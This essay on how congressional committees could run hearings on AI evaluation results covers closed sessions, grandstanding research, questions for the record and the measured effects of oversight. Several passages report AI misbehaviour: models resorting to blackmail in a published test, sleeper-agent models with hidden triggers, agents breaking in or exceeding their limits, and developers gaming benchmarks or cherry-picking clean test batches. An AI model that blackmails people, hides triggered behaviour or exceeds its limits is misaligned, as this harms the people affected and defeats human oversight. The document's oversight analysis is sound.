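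The committee's chair, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by promising to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Afterwards, Senator Pete Ricketts said lawmakers still needed Nvidia's emails and texts.

Interviewing a witness privately before the public hearing makes sense, but two days was too short a gap. The House committees planned to release a transcript, but the senators probably didn't have it when they questioned Huang. For an AI hearing in September, staff could interview each developer's head of testing and decision-maker separately in August, once the documents have arrived. Two or three hours each would be enough for routine results. Members could then use the transcripts to question the witnesses together in public.

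### What should stay secret

The risk of helping attackers is the strongest reason to close part of a hearing. Companies will also want to protect trade secrets, and some members will say that engineers speak more frankly without cameras. Huang's interview is some evidence against that last claim, but he was a chief executive in a scandal with lawyers beside him, and an engineer explaining an odd test result in a routine interview may well be franker.

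A House committee can vote to close a hearing if the testimony would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law-enforcement information, or violate a law or House rule, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can also close a hearing for testimony that may defame, degrade or incriminate someone. It cannot close one just to protect trade secrets or encourage candour, though Senate rules allow closure to protect some trade secrets that the government has obtained in confidence.

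Any representative can attend a closed House hearing unless the full House votes otherwise. If a company has a good reason to keep a commercial detail confidential, a staff interview or a supervised reading room would protect it better.

Congress has already tried handling AI mostly in private. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an AI policy centre that campaigns for public participation, complain that the press and public could not observe the nine AI Insight Forums of 2023 or assess the guests' claims. The forums led to a report that emphasised new funding and, in their view, included little about safeguards. They argue that the secrecy also helped defeat several AI bills, because outsiders understood neither the proposals nor the need to act.

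Their argument about the bills is hard to prove, because most bills fail and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Their complaint that claims made in closed meetings can't be checked is stronger. If an executive tells senators in private that a test is rigorous, an outside researcher who knows it isn't will never get the chance to correct the claim.

Private meetings can also exclude one party. In December 2025 Huang met privately with only the Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and most of them declined to discuss the conversation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The Democrats asked for public testimony and got it a year later, after the scandal.

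Secrecy was easier to justify in April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff about new models with advanced hacking abilities. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from public release. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, said such meetings helped ensure "Congress is asking the right questions", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. He was probably right, since staff who have seen how a model finds a flaw can write better questions about it.

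At another briefing that month, members saw how someone could use AI models with disabled safeguards to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, they told reporters that it was "very scary" and "rather frightening". The public heard how the members felt, but not how often the technique worked or whether the developers had fixed the problem. The presenters had good reason to withhold the prompts, but they could have published the number of attempts and successes without helping anyone plan an attack.

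The Australian hearing suggests that a witness can testify in detail in public without revealing much sensitive information. Kwon described dates, delays, monitoring and who should have been told. When asked about computing power, he gave a range, saying that a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's total now went to making its models behave as intended. Members could use that range at the next hearing, and a competitor would learn little from it.

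A committee could make it a rule to discuss conclusions, test conditions and decisions in public, and to keep methods that would help an attacker for closed session.

| Subject | In public | In closed session |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | The score, number of runs, computing budget, and whether the network had active defenders | Working attack code and flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Test of weapons safeguards | How many people tried, for how long, how often they got through, and what the developer changed | The prompts that worked and the dangerous answers |
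| Break-in by an AI agent | What happened, when the company knew, whom it told, and whether it stopped the test | Passwords, logs and weaknesses that another attacker could use |

Some material won't clearly belong in either the open or the closed session. For example, saying that testers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts explains why a safeguard failed, but it also gives other people a method to try. Staff could ask the evaluator and CAISI whether a detail would let someone do something harmful that they couldn't already do with published information. The developer should be consulted too but shouldn't decide, because it can easily mistake an embarrassing result for a dangerous one.

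After each closed session, the chair and ranking member could publish a one-page notice listing the subject, the witnesses, the session's length and any conclusions they can safely state. They should also set a date to reconsider releasing the transcript, because most of the reason for keeping a flaw secret is gone once the developer has fixed it. A House committee can release closed testimony by a vote with a majority of its members present.

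### A timetable for half a day

Under this plan, a 12-member subcommittee could examine two developers in four hours, or four developers in two mornings. Each developer sends its head of testing and the person who approved the release. Everyone submits written statements in advance so that the companies don't need to read theirs aloud.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | The chair and ranking member open the hearing, with five minutes each including the witnesses' oath |
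| 9:10–9:30 | An independent evaluator and a CAISI official explain the results sheets, with ten minutes each |
| 9:30–10:10 | The first developer joins the evaluator at the table. Staff ask questions for 20 minutes, then one member from each party for ten minutes |
| 10:10–10:50 | The second developer takes its turn in the same way |
| 10:50–11:00 | Break |
| 11:00–12:00 | All witnesses return, and each of the 12 members has five minutes |
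| 12:00–12:10 | The chair reads out the questions that witnesses have not answered and sets a date for each written reply |
| 12:10–12:20 | Members vote to close the session, and staff clear the room |
| 12:20–13:00 | Members discuss attack methods, unfixed flaws and disputed redactions in private |

The parties split the staff time equally. Members must vote in public to close the session, with a majority (seven of the 12) present. The vote comes late because members are most likely to be there just after their own turns. If nothing on the results sheets needs secrecy, the committee can skip the vote and use the last 50 minutes for a second round of questions.

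Senior officials often prefer not to share a panel with private companies. If CAISI's witness insists on appearing separately, members could question the witness right after the opening explanation and shorten the second developer's session.

The plan depends on the ranking member's goodwill. A single objection could undo its informal parts. If all 12 members claimed their five minutes with each of the six witnesses, their questions alone would take six hours.

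## How hearings become performances, and what reduces it

Even when the timetable lets members question witnesses properly, many make speeches instead, and many witnesses give rehearsed answers. People tend to call any hearing they dislike "theatre", so a committee that wants to judge its own hearings needs a test that would give members of both parties the same result.

It could treat an exchange as a performance if all of these are true:

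- No answer to the question could have told the committee anything it did not already know.
- The witness's reply added nothing to the written testimony or to what the company had published.
- Nobody used the exchange later, in a letter, a report, a bill or another hearing.

Staff can check the question and answer against the transcript the next day, but they may have to wait a year to learn whether anyone used the exchange.

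Tone is not part of the test, because an exchange can be informative even when it is angry, or empty even when it is polite. *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight* (Eldes, Fong and Lowande, 2023) quotes a Mr Lynch, who was furious that a 19-year-old had won a $300 million government contract. He asked a panel of officials whether anyone had lost their job over it. He was plainly trying to embarrass them, but one of them also had to say on the record that nobody had.

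### Why members make speeches

Members of Congress grandstand when they use hearing time to send a political message instead of seeking information. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park scored more than a million statements that House members made in 12,820 committee hearings between 1997 and 2016. She counted a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a subjective position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness.

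Park hired 169 online workers who had passed a short test to compare 3,000 paragraphs in random pairs and pick the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. A statistical model turned their 30,000 choices into scores, assuming that a worker picks paragraph *j* over paragraph *i* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−b(aⱼ − aᵢ))), where the *a*s are the two paragraphs' scores and *b* is the worker's reliability. Park then trained machine-learning models to predict the scores from the words and used them to score every statement from 0 to 100. For 300 paragraphs that Park had held back from training, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the human scores, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for judging a single remark.

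The same member grandstanded more when in the minority party. The difference was about 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 when the other party held both the House and the presidency. Both differences are small compared with how much a member's score usually varies between two-year terms (a standard deviation of 4.3 points). Members also scored about 2.5 points higher on the four most powerful committees than on their other committees, and about 2 points higher on those dealing with foreign affairs and security. Park attributes this to members making speeches where they have little power to make law. This could easily apply to AI, since an ordinary committee member with no prospect of passing an AI bill has few more useful ways to spend five minutes of questioning.

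Her scores are relative, so they can't be used to measure what share of question time is spent on grandstanding. They also barely increased over the 20 years, which is some evidence against the common complaint that hearings keep getting worse.

*Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (Park, 2023) compared the scores with House election results. Members won 0.07 percentage points more of the next vote when their average score was one point higher than in their other terms. Park calls this surprisingly large, about the same as the effect of three more television advertisements. But in 72% of cases, a member's score changed by no more than 4.3 points from one term to the next, which corresponds to at most 0.3 percentage points of the vote, and few House races are that close.

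Park also reports a raw comparison in which members whose scores jumped by more than 10 points gained 6.6% in vote share on average. Most of that increase probably had causes other than grandstanding, since her main estimate implies a gain of about 0.7 points for a 10-point jump.

Even the smaller figure is only a correlation. Park found that a member's grandstanding was not associated with a higher vote at the previous election, which makes it less likely that popularity caused the speeches. The results were mixed when she allowed for each member's own trend over time.

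She also found that the link between grandstanding and votes was strongest in hearings where many members spoke, which she used as a sign of public attention, and negative in those where the fewest did. Political action committees, which donate to candidates on behalf of companies and other interest groups, did not respond to grandstanding but gave more to members who got bills through. Other things being equal, the most effective lawmaker in the data could expect about $590,000 more from them per term than the least effective, while voters did not appear to reward effectiveness. A member may therefore be able to berate an AI executive on camera without losing corporate donations, as long as the speech doesn't lead to a bill.

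Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how a policy is being carried out. They suggest that media coverage encourages grandstanding.

### What confrontation is good for

Eldes and colleagues asked current and former congressional staff to compare exchanges from two oversight committees between 2007 and 2010. The staff rated how much each exchange presented or requested facts and, separately, how much the member was trying to make the witness embarrassed, angry or uncomfortable. The two ratings had a small positive correlation, so the more confrontational exchanges were, if anything, slightly more factual. More members attended the more confrontational hearings.

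People without experience of Congress saw the exchanges very differently, rating information and confrontation as strongly opposed. Park's scores also came from non-experts, so they may count some hard factual questioning as grandstanding. In one of her training examples, a member says he is passionate about a programme and asks why the witness proposed cutting it by nearly 40%. The workers were supposed to mark this as the more grandstanding of two statements, even though it asks an official to justify a decision.

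Eldes and colleagues measured whether members tried to get facts, but not whether witnesses supplied them. Their evidence also covers only four years of oversight, and AI companies may react differently to hostile questions. Still, their findings are a good reason not to try to make hearings comfortable for everyone.

Confrontation can be worthwhile even when members learn nothing from it. In April 1994, then-Representative Ron Wyden asked seven tobacco chief executives whether they believed nicotine was not addictive, and each said it was not. Members already knew this was the industry's position. Within weeks, newspapers reported on a leaked 1963 memo in which one company's lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive. Prosecutors never charged the executives with perjury, but their testimony became a famous example of the industry's dishonesty, and a federal judge cited it in 2006 when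 she ruled that the companies had deceived the public.

A public hearing can also change what companies do before anyone has asked a question. On 31 January 2024, senators questioned the heads of Snap, Meta and other social media companies about the sexual exploitation of children online. Snap had endorsed a child-safety bill the week before. At the hearing, Josh Hawley pressed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to apologise to families in the room, and he stood up and did so. Senators learned little about Meta's products from the apology, but voters saw that both parties cared about the subject. That July, the Senate passed the bill Snap had endorsed, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended.

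In these cases, confrontation put a company's position on the record or drew attention to an existing proposal. It could do the same in an AI hearing. If a senator already knows that a developer released a model after an outside tester warned against it, the senator may be right to ask about it in public, so that the company has to defend the decision.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

Claims can go unchallenged even when members are trying to learn, as happened in the longest series of congressional hearings on AI so far. In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". They covered possible rules, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Across the six hearings, 21 witnesses testified over 15 hours.

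Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read the testimony to find ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and noted the assumptions in them. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often used and senators accepted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it are advancing American values.

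Her best evidence is how speakers described AI's benefits. At the first hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that his company hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

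At the same hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach complains that Russell did not explain the figure there. Russell had published a similar calculation in a 2019 book, based on raising everyone to the living standard of a rich country. A senator who asked about the figure's source would have learned that it assumed success on an enormous scale.

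Leach is less convincing when she argues that senators got these ideas from industry. She quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, about four months later. Senator Chris Coons also raised competition with China at the first hearing. Senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private, or may already have believed them.

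Her method can't settle which. She coded the testimony alone, so we don't know whether another reader would have found the same themes, and she doesn't report how often each one came up. She also went looking for ideas that serve the industry. She writes that ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, but she lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them as industry alone. Several others had worked in the industry or had ties to it.

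Leach's paper also leaves out facts that don't fit its claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Altman proposed government licensing at the first hearing, and that September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included it.

### Altman in 2023 and in 2025

Altman's licensing proposal answered a good question from Senator John Kennedy, who asked the witnesses at the May 2023 hearing to say in plain English what rules they would make. Altman said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability that could also revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits of whether developers met those standards.

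Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He now wanted a single "light touch" federal framework, according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*.

The two positions are hard to reconcile, though not quite opposites. In 2023 Altman had already said that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models, and licensing a developer is different from approving each model. He may have changed his mind for good reasons. But his answers suited the people asking: Blumenthal wanted regulation in 2023, while Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, opened it by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with the "command and control policies of Europe".

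The four witnesses at the 2025 hearing were all technology executives, and all urged Congress to streamline policy for AI projects. The hearing was polite, with little grandstanding, but it left the industry's claims untested because no independent evaluator was there to dispute them.

Altman's 2023 answer is still useful because preparation can't change the transcript. A member could quote it to him and ask which of his proposed tests OpenAI now runs, whether independent auditors check the results, and what he has learned since then that made approval look disastrous.

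### Better questions in June 2025

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing the next month called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025) that much of it was rhetoric about winning. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played what he said was a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. Unlike the wiring demonstration at the Toyota hearings, the clip could not be mistaken for a test result.

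Other members asked about research. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about a test in which the company's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. He also asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Clark said testing for them would probably take about a month. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI systems in effect write their own rules and would soon do their own research, and asked what that meant.

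Another member pointed out that government safety testing was voluntary and asked whether the law should require a minimum third-party check. Clark replied that it was too early, because the government and the companies first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Mowshowitz wanted him to say yes, and was frustrated throughout that Clark kept drawing back from the most alarming implications of his own testimony.

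Mowshowitz believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he judges questions partly by how seriously the questioner takes that danger. But the exchange on third-party checks was good on less controversial grounds, because it produced a reason and a date. Clark's year ended in June 2026, so a committee can now ask him whether the agreed tests exist and, if they do, whether he still thinks it is too early to require them.

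The other problem was a lack of time. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked two other questions before she raised superintelligence, and left no time for an answer. Seth Moulton asked what an international agreement on AI should include, and his time ran out just as the witness got to superintelligence.

### Making speeches less rewarding

A committee can't change what voters like, but it can give members something to do besides perform. It could assign each member one results sheet, let that member lead the questions on it, and credit the member by name in what it publishes afterwards. It could also build the hearing around whether developers did what they promised at the last one, since Lewallen and colleagues found less grandstanding in hearings on implementation.

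Park's data offer some further support. The House Armed Services Committee scored low for grandstanding even though it deals with security. Park thinks this is probably because writing the annual defence policy act keeps its members busy with legislation. She also found that the same member's average score was lower in terms when that member made more statements. This may be because real questioning involves many short turns, in which case longer question times should help. But members who care about a subject may both speak more often and grandstand less, so the format might not be the cause.

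The main objection is that a quieter hearing could lose its audience, including the members who attend for the confrontation. Credit in a committee report is also a weaker incentive for members than a video clip that a million people watch. A subcommittee could keep the ordinary five-minute round at the end, as the half-day timetable does, so that members can speak to voters after someone has questioned the witnesses properly.

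### Getting past rehearsed answers

Rehearsal is mostly a problem when members ask predictable questions that a witness can answer in general terms. A committee could send its factual questions two weeks ahead, require written answers, and use the hearing for follow-ups that the witness has not seen. Written answers can be revealing, as the FAA's were in the Boeing investigation.

Lawyers will draft the answers to any questions members send before the hearing, which does little harm when the question is about a model's version number or test dates. But members should not send questions that ask a company to justify its decisions, or share the earlier statements they plan to quote.

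The committee can also invite witnesses who have less to gain from their testimony. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) records the affiliations of most of the 755,540 witnesses who testified at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Government officials were the largest group, at 25%. About 9% of witnesses came from corporations, and 8% came from think tanks and universities.

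For House hearings from 1997 to 2016, the researchers also counted words associated with analysis, such as those common in requests for information. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and individual citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was modest, at 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in testimony of average length (1,923 words). Word counts also can't show whether testimony was true, since a company's head of testing could use many analytical words while misleading a committee.

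Ban and colleagues found that committees invite more officials and researchers when they are exploring a subject than when they are considering a bill. Once there is a bill, they invite more witnesses from unions, trade associations and other groups, who can tell members who will support it. Regular hearings on evaluation results would usually come before any bill, so the committee should find it easier to invite technical witnesses.

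January's change of control could make this harder. Under divided government, committees invited relatively fewer officials, especially on subjects the president considered important, and instead invited more witnesses from think tanks and universities. A Democratic committee might likewise leave out CAISI because it belongs to the Trump administration. That would be a mistake, because university researchers can't supply what CAISI's staff know about its tests.

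Committees also need staff who can find good technical witnesses. After Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on Congress's own experts invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, even though they had less in-house expertise to draw on.

### Questioning the premise

A chair who titles a hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" tells the witnesses in advance which conclusion to support. At the hearing, Dunn asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence expert, which strategic mistakes Congress might make as AI became more powerful. Mahnken named weak export controls and too much regulation. Mowshowitz complained that this answer left out every other danger.

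A committee could choose as its title a question that evaluation results can answer, such as "Did the safeguards on models released since March work?" It could also invite at least one witness who disagrees with the chair. The British hearings on monetary policy, which started from the Bank of England's inflation report, are modest evidence that a shared document helps. But members can ask good questions even when the title is poorly chosen, as they did at the June 2025 hearing.

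The objection is that competition with China matters. If testing delays an American model by six months and a Chinese company overtakes its developer, members should want to know. A committee that refused to discuss this would just replace one framing with another, and half its members might stop attending.

Members would do better to ask for evidence about the supposed conflict between safety and speed. In June 2025 Clark argued that safety helps companies sell their products, as airbags and seat belts helped to sell cars, while Mahnken said that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Both statements are vague enough to be true. Members could ask each developer how many days its last three releases waited for safety tests to finish, what the tests found, and whether the company fixed anything as a result. A wait of four days would weaken the argument that testing could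 make the country lose to China, while a wait of four months would give members a real trade-off to discuss.

### Keeping developers testing and publishing

Hearings can also worsen the evidence by discouraging companies from running tests and publishing the results. A company that publishes an alarming result may have to explain it on television, while a company that never ran the test can truthfully tell Congress that it has no evidence of danger.

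In June 2025, Anthropic was the only AI developer at the witness table, and Dunn questioned it about its own published experiments. Yet a study Anthropic had released days earlier covered 16 models from several companies, and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI had also resorted to blackmail in most runs of one scenario. Clark told Dunn that publishing such research was a reason to worry less, and that there should be more of it. He was right about publishing, but a competitor's lawyer watching could have concluded that it was safer not to publish.

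This concern rests more on incentives than on direct evidence. Companies have published late or not at all when the choice was theirs. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the first model card for it. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company is known to have done this because of a hearing. California's SB 53 now limits companies' choice over whether and when to publish, but developers still have a lot of control over which tests they run.

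Developers also have some control over which result to quote. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of attempts at a task, and a developer tests it in batches of 20 attempts. The chance that a batch contains no misbehaviour is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the developer runs five batches, the chance that at least one contains no misbehaviour is 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵, or nearly half. The developer could then truthfully report that its model did not misbehave once in 20 attempts.

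A developer can also tune a model to the test. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta had earned the score with an experimental version optimised for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. If senators quote the same safety figure every six months, companies have a reason to improve that figure by the easiest method.

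The simplest remedy is to ask developers to explain what they left unpublished. The committee should ask every developer the same questions about the same dangers, and the chair could begin with the company that published least. The standing request for a list of all tests, including abandoned ones, would expose the clean batch in the example above if the developer had to list each batch. An independent evaluator could also run one test that the companies had not seen. These measures depend on honest records and access to the models. Using a new test each time would also make results as hard to compare as FITARA's changing grades.

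Congress could also be more lenient with companies that report problems themselves. Since the 1970s, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has collected more than a million reports, which suggests that people disclose more when they face less punishment for it. But hearings are usually public, so companies wouldn't have the confidentiality that pilots do. A developer could also publish a serious failure mainly to get lenient treatment, and no chair can promise that other members will be lenient.

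A chair could still make a narrower commitment to ask a company that disclosed a problem what it did next, and to save hostile questions for failures the company hid or did not fix. Staff should also compare each developer's list of tests with the previous one. If a test disappears soon after a senator quotes its result, the company should have to explain why.

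## Following up, and judging whether a hearing worked

A committee that holds hearings in March and September has about six months between them to get the missing answers, record what witnesses promised and publish its conclusions. Researchers have measured the effects of hearings mostly on federal agencies and hardly at all on companies.

### From the last question to the next hearing

Follow-up begins with questions for the record, which members send to witnesses in writing after the hearing. Each committee sets its own deadlines, and a witness who misses one faces no automatic penalty. After a hearing on 10 March 2027, for example, members could send their questions by 17 March and ask for answers by 7 April. Staff should merge duplicates and mark the few questions that matter most, because a company that receives 60 can answer the 50 easy ones and say that it cooperated. Staff should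 also publish each answer as it arrives, because committees can take months to print a hearing record, and by then the developer may have replaced the model in question.

Witnesses also get to check the transcript, but House rules let them fix only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. An executive who said that a model had never left its test environment can't change "never" to "rarely". To change the substance, a witness should send a dated letter, which the committee can print beside the original words. The chair should invite such letters from evaluators too, who may find a scoring error weeks later. A prompt correction makes a false statement look more like a mistake, but it doesn't automatically remove the legal risk.

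Staff can then search the transcript and written answers for promises and put them in a public log. Each entry needs the witness's exact words, the promised action, the date, and the evidence that would show whether the company has done it.

Few promises are that precise when a witness makes them. Suppose a head of testing says her company will "look at" outside review of its hacking tests. Staff could write back to ask whether an outside reviewer will see the results for the next model, and by when. If the company says yes, by 1 September, staff can log that promise, and the reviewer can confirm whether it was kept. If the company says no, staff can log the refusal. Promises by CAISI belong in the log as well.

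The next step is a committee report, which could still influence the annual defence policy act if it came out in mid-May. Niskanen Center's *Investigating the investigators* describes a Senate inquiry into the national organ transplant network whose final report called for more competition among contractors. Many of the recommendations became law in 2023. The report cited experts who forecast 28,000 more transplants a year. The law is evidence that the inquiry influenced Congress, but not yet that it helped patients.

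The committee can ask GAO to look into questions that take longer to answer, such as whether CAISI's tests are adequate. Judging by how long its chatbot audit took, GAO might answer an April request by the following March.

If the evidence suggests that a company broke the law, the committee can refer the matter to the Justice Department or to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices. Neither agency has to act on a referral. California may be another route, because SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

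Congress can also change the law or attach conditions to funding. It could hold back part of CAISI's budget until an overdue report arrives, although withholding money from a small testing unit because it tests too little could easily backfire. Developers don't depend on Congress for their budgets, but Congress could require them to hand over full evaluation results before they can sell AI to the government.

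The September hearing should open with the overdue entries in the log, before any new results. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) quotes Mark Meadows, a Republican subcommittee chair who prepared for this kind of follow-up at a 2016 hearing. He was frustrated that the health department kept blaming others for its improper payments, which are payments an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. He told the department's deputy chief financial officer that he wanted to know specifically what it would do differently before the next annual report. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, backed him.

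### What a minority can do alone

Republicans will be in the minority in both chambers from January, and they will still be able to take many of these steps.

| Step | Can the minority do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Questions for the record | Yes, but it cannot normally issue a subpoena if the witness ignores them |
| Correction of testimony | It can ask, and the witness decides |
| Commitments log | Yes, as an unofficial list |
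| Report | It can publish its own, or add dissenting views to the committee's |
| Request to GAO | Yes. GAO gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's |
| Referral to an agency | Yes, by letter |
| Legislation or funding conditions | It can propose them but needs votes from the majority |
| Next hearing | No |

Democrats used several of these options in their last weeks as the minority (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Four ranking members gave President Trump until 8 December to answer questions about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Greg Casar and 36 colleagues asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google's plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for students. But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee,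 could only urge its chair to hold a public hearing with Huang. Jim Himes complained that the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee had kept the committee out of Huang's private interview.

A minority report can also dispute the purpose of an inquiry. Democrats on one committee called an investigation of climate-conscious investors "an abuse of the Committee's oversight authority", according to ImpactAlpha's *On hearings and being heard*.

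A 1928 law provides a less familiar way to get records from CAISI. It lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request information from a federal agency. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce such a request, and the law does not cover a developer's own files.

### Whether agencies change after a hearing

Feinstein tested whether agencies' failings recur less often after a hearing. He collected 14,431 "infractions", or criticisms of federal agencies made from 1991 to 2012 in inspectors general's reports, GAO's lists of top challenges, and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Committees held a hearing within a year on 5,202 of them. He checked whether the same kind of criticism of the same agency came up again in the second year.

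Committees choose which failings to examine, so a simple comparison could mislead. Feinstein illustrates this with the car-safety regulator, NHTSA, which was slow to carry out a 2000 law on tyre safety. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised it for four things:

- It was late with a database of defects. House members complained at a hearing the next month, and NHTSA finished the first phase that year.
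- It was also late with a rule on tyre-pressure warnings. Members complained about that too, but NHTSA still had no valid rule in September 2004.
- Its staff made inconsistent decisions about recalls. Members did not raise this, and NHTSA dealt with it anyway.
- It was overspending. Members ignored the problem, and it continued.

Having analysts check each other's recall decisions was much easier than writing a technical rule that carmakers would fight. Hearings will look more effective than they are if committees mostly pick easy problems, and less effective than they are if committees mostly pick hard ones.

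Feinstein dealt with this by pairing each infraction that got a hearing with a similar one that did not. The pairs matched exactly on subject and two-year Congress, and closely on nine other factors, such as how often newspapers criticised the agency over the problem and how far the agency's politics were from the committee's. Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5% in relative terms. For the most politically prominent infractions, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error included zero.

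Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not account for whether a problem mattered to donors or was a member's pet cause. He also sorted problems into only 42 subjects, so he might have linked an infraction to a hearing about a different problem at the same agency. An infraction may also seem not to recur only because its critics had moved on.

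Party politics also affects which subjects committees choose. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) found in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* that committees tend to pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House. Democratic committees may therefore examine CAISI more closely in 2027 than they would under a Democratic president, whatever the quality of its work.

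Feinstein thinks hearings work mainly because agencies fear that Congress will legislate if they don't change. He found that a committee was more likely to hold a hearing when its views were close to those of its chamber, which makes the threat believable. An AI developer that thinks Congress is too divided to pass anything has less to fear.

Ban and Hill found a smaller effect when they studied improper payments, which both parties want to reduce. These payments totalled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. After an agency's officials testified about them, its improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year. For individual programmes, the rate fell by about 0.17 points. The average programme's rate was 5.9% in 2021. An agency improving by 0.1 points a year would take a decade to lower its rate by one point.

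The estimates depend on the method. One alternative gave a lasting drop of 1.5 points, while another showed no substantial effect. Earlier changes in an agency's rate did not predict whether it would get a hearing, which makes the selection problem less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

The reported rate also tended to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials had started looking harder for mistakes. Similarly, if a committee asks how often AI agents exceed their limits, an honest developer may improve its monitoring and report more incidents in September than in March.

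The two studies are compatible. Feinstein asked whether a criticism came up again, across problems of every kind, while Ban and Hill measured the size of one problem that Congress has complained about for more than 20 years. Hearings seem to help agencies fix some problems, but a committee should not expect a hearing to solve a difficult one.

### Hearings and presidential approval

Hearings can also put pressure on a president. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, counted 3,507 congressional hearings between 1953 and 2006 into alleged misconduct in the executive branch. They compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating and found that 20 more days in a month lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points.

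The selection problem here is that low approval could cause the investigations, since an unpopular president is a more tempting target. Kriner and Schickler addressed this by using the number of days Congress was in session, which affects how many hearings it can hold but, they argue, has no separate effect on approval. That assumption could fail if a busy Congress hurts the president in other ways, such as by fighting over bills.

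They also ran an experiment in 2011 with 1,167 people recruited online. Everyone read a short news story about new greenhouse-gas regulations, and 48% of those who read nothing more approved of President Obama. Approval was 8 points lower among people who also read that a Democratic-led Senate committee was investigating whether his administration had abused its powers. It was 5.5 points lower when the committee was Republican, a difference that was only borderline significant. When "some political observers" made the same charge, approval was 47%, almost the same as with no charge. The participants were young, with a median age of 28, and few were Republicans, so the figures may not hold for the whole country. But the experiment suggests that people take an accusation more seriously when it comes from a committee, especially one led by the president's own party.

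Kriner and Schickler identified another 9,761 oversight hearings that did not allege misconduct, and these did not lower presidential approval. Regular hearings on AI evaluations would mostly be of this kind, so they probably wouldn't worry a president much.

A fall in approval is also different from a change in policy, though it can lead to one. In the 1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. President Gerald Ford then issued an executive order in 1976, hoping to prevent tougher restrictions by Congress, according to The Monkey Cage's *2018 Midterm Election* (2018).

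### What is known about companies

For AI developers, the most useful study would compare how companies behave after a hearing with how similar companies behave without one. No large study of this kind appears to exist. The closest research covers advertising, prices and share values.

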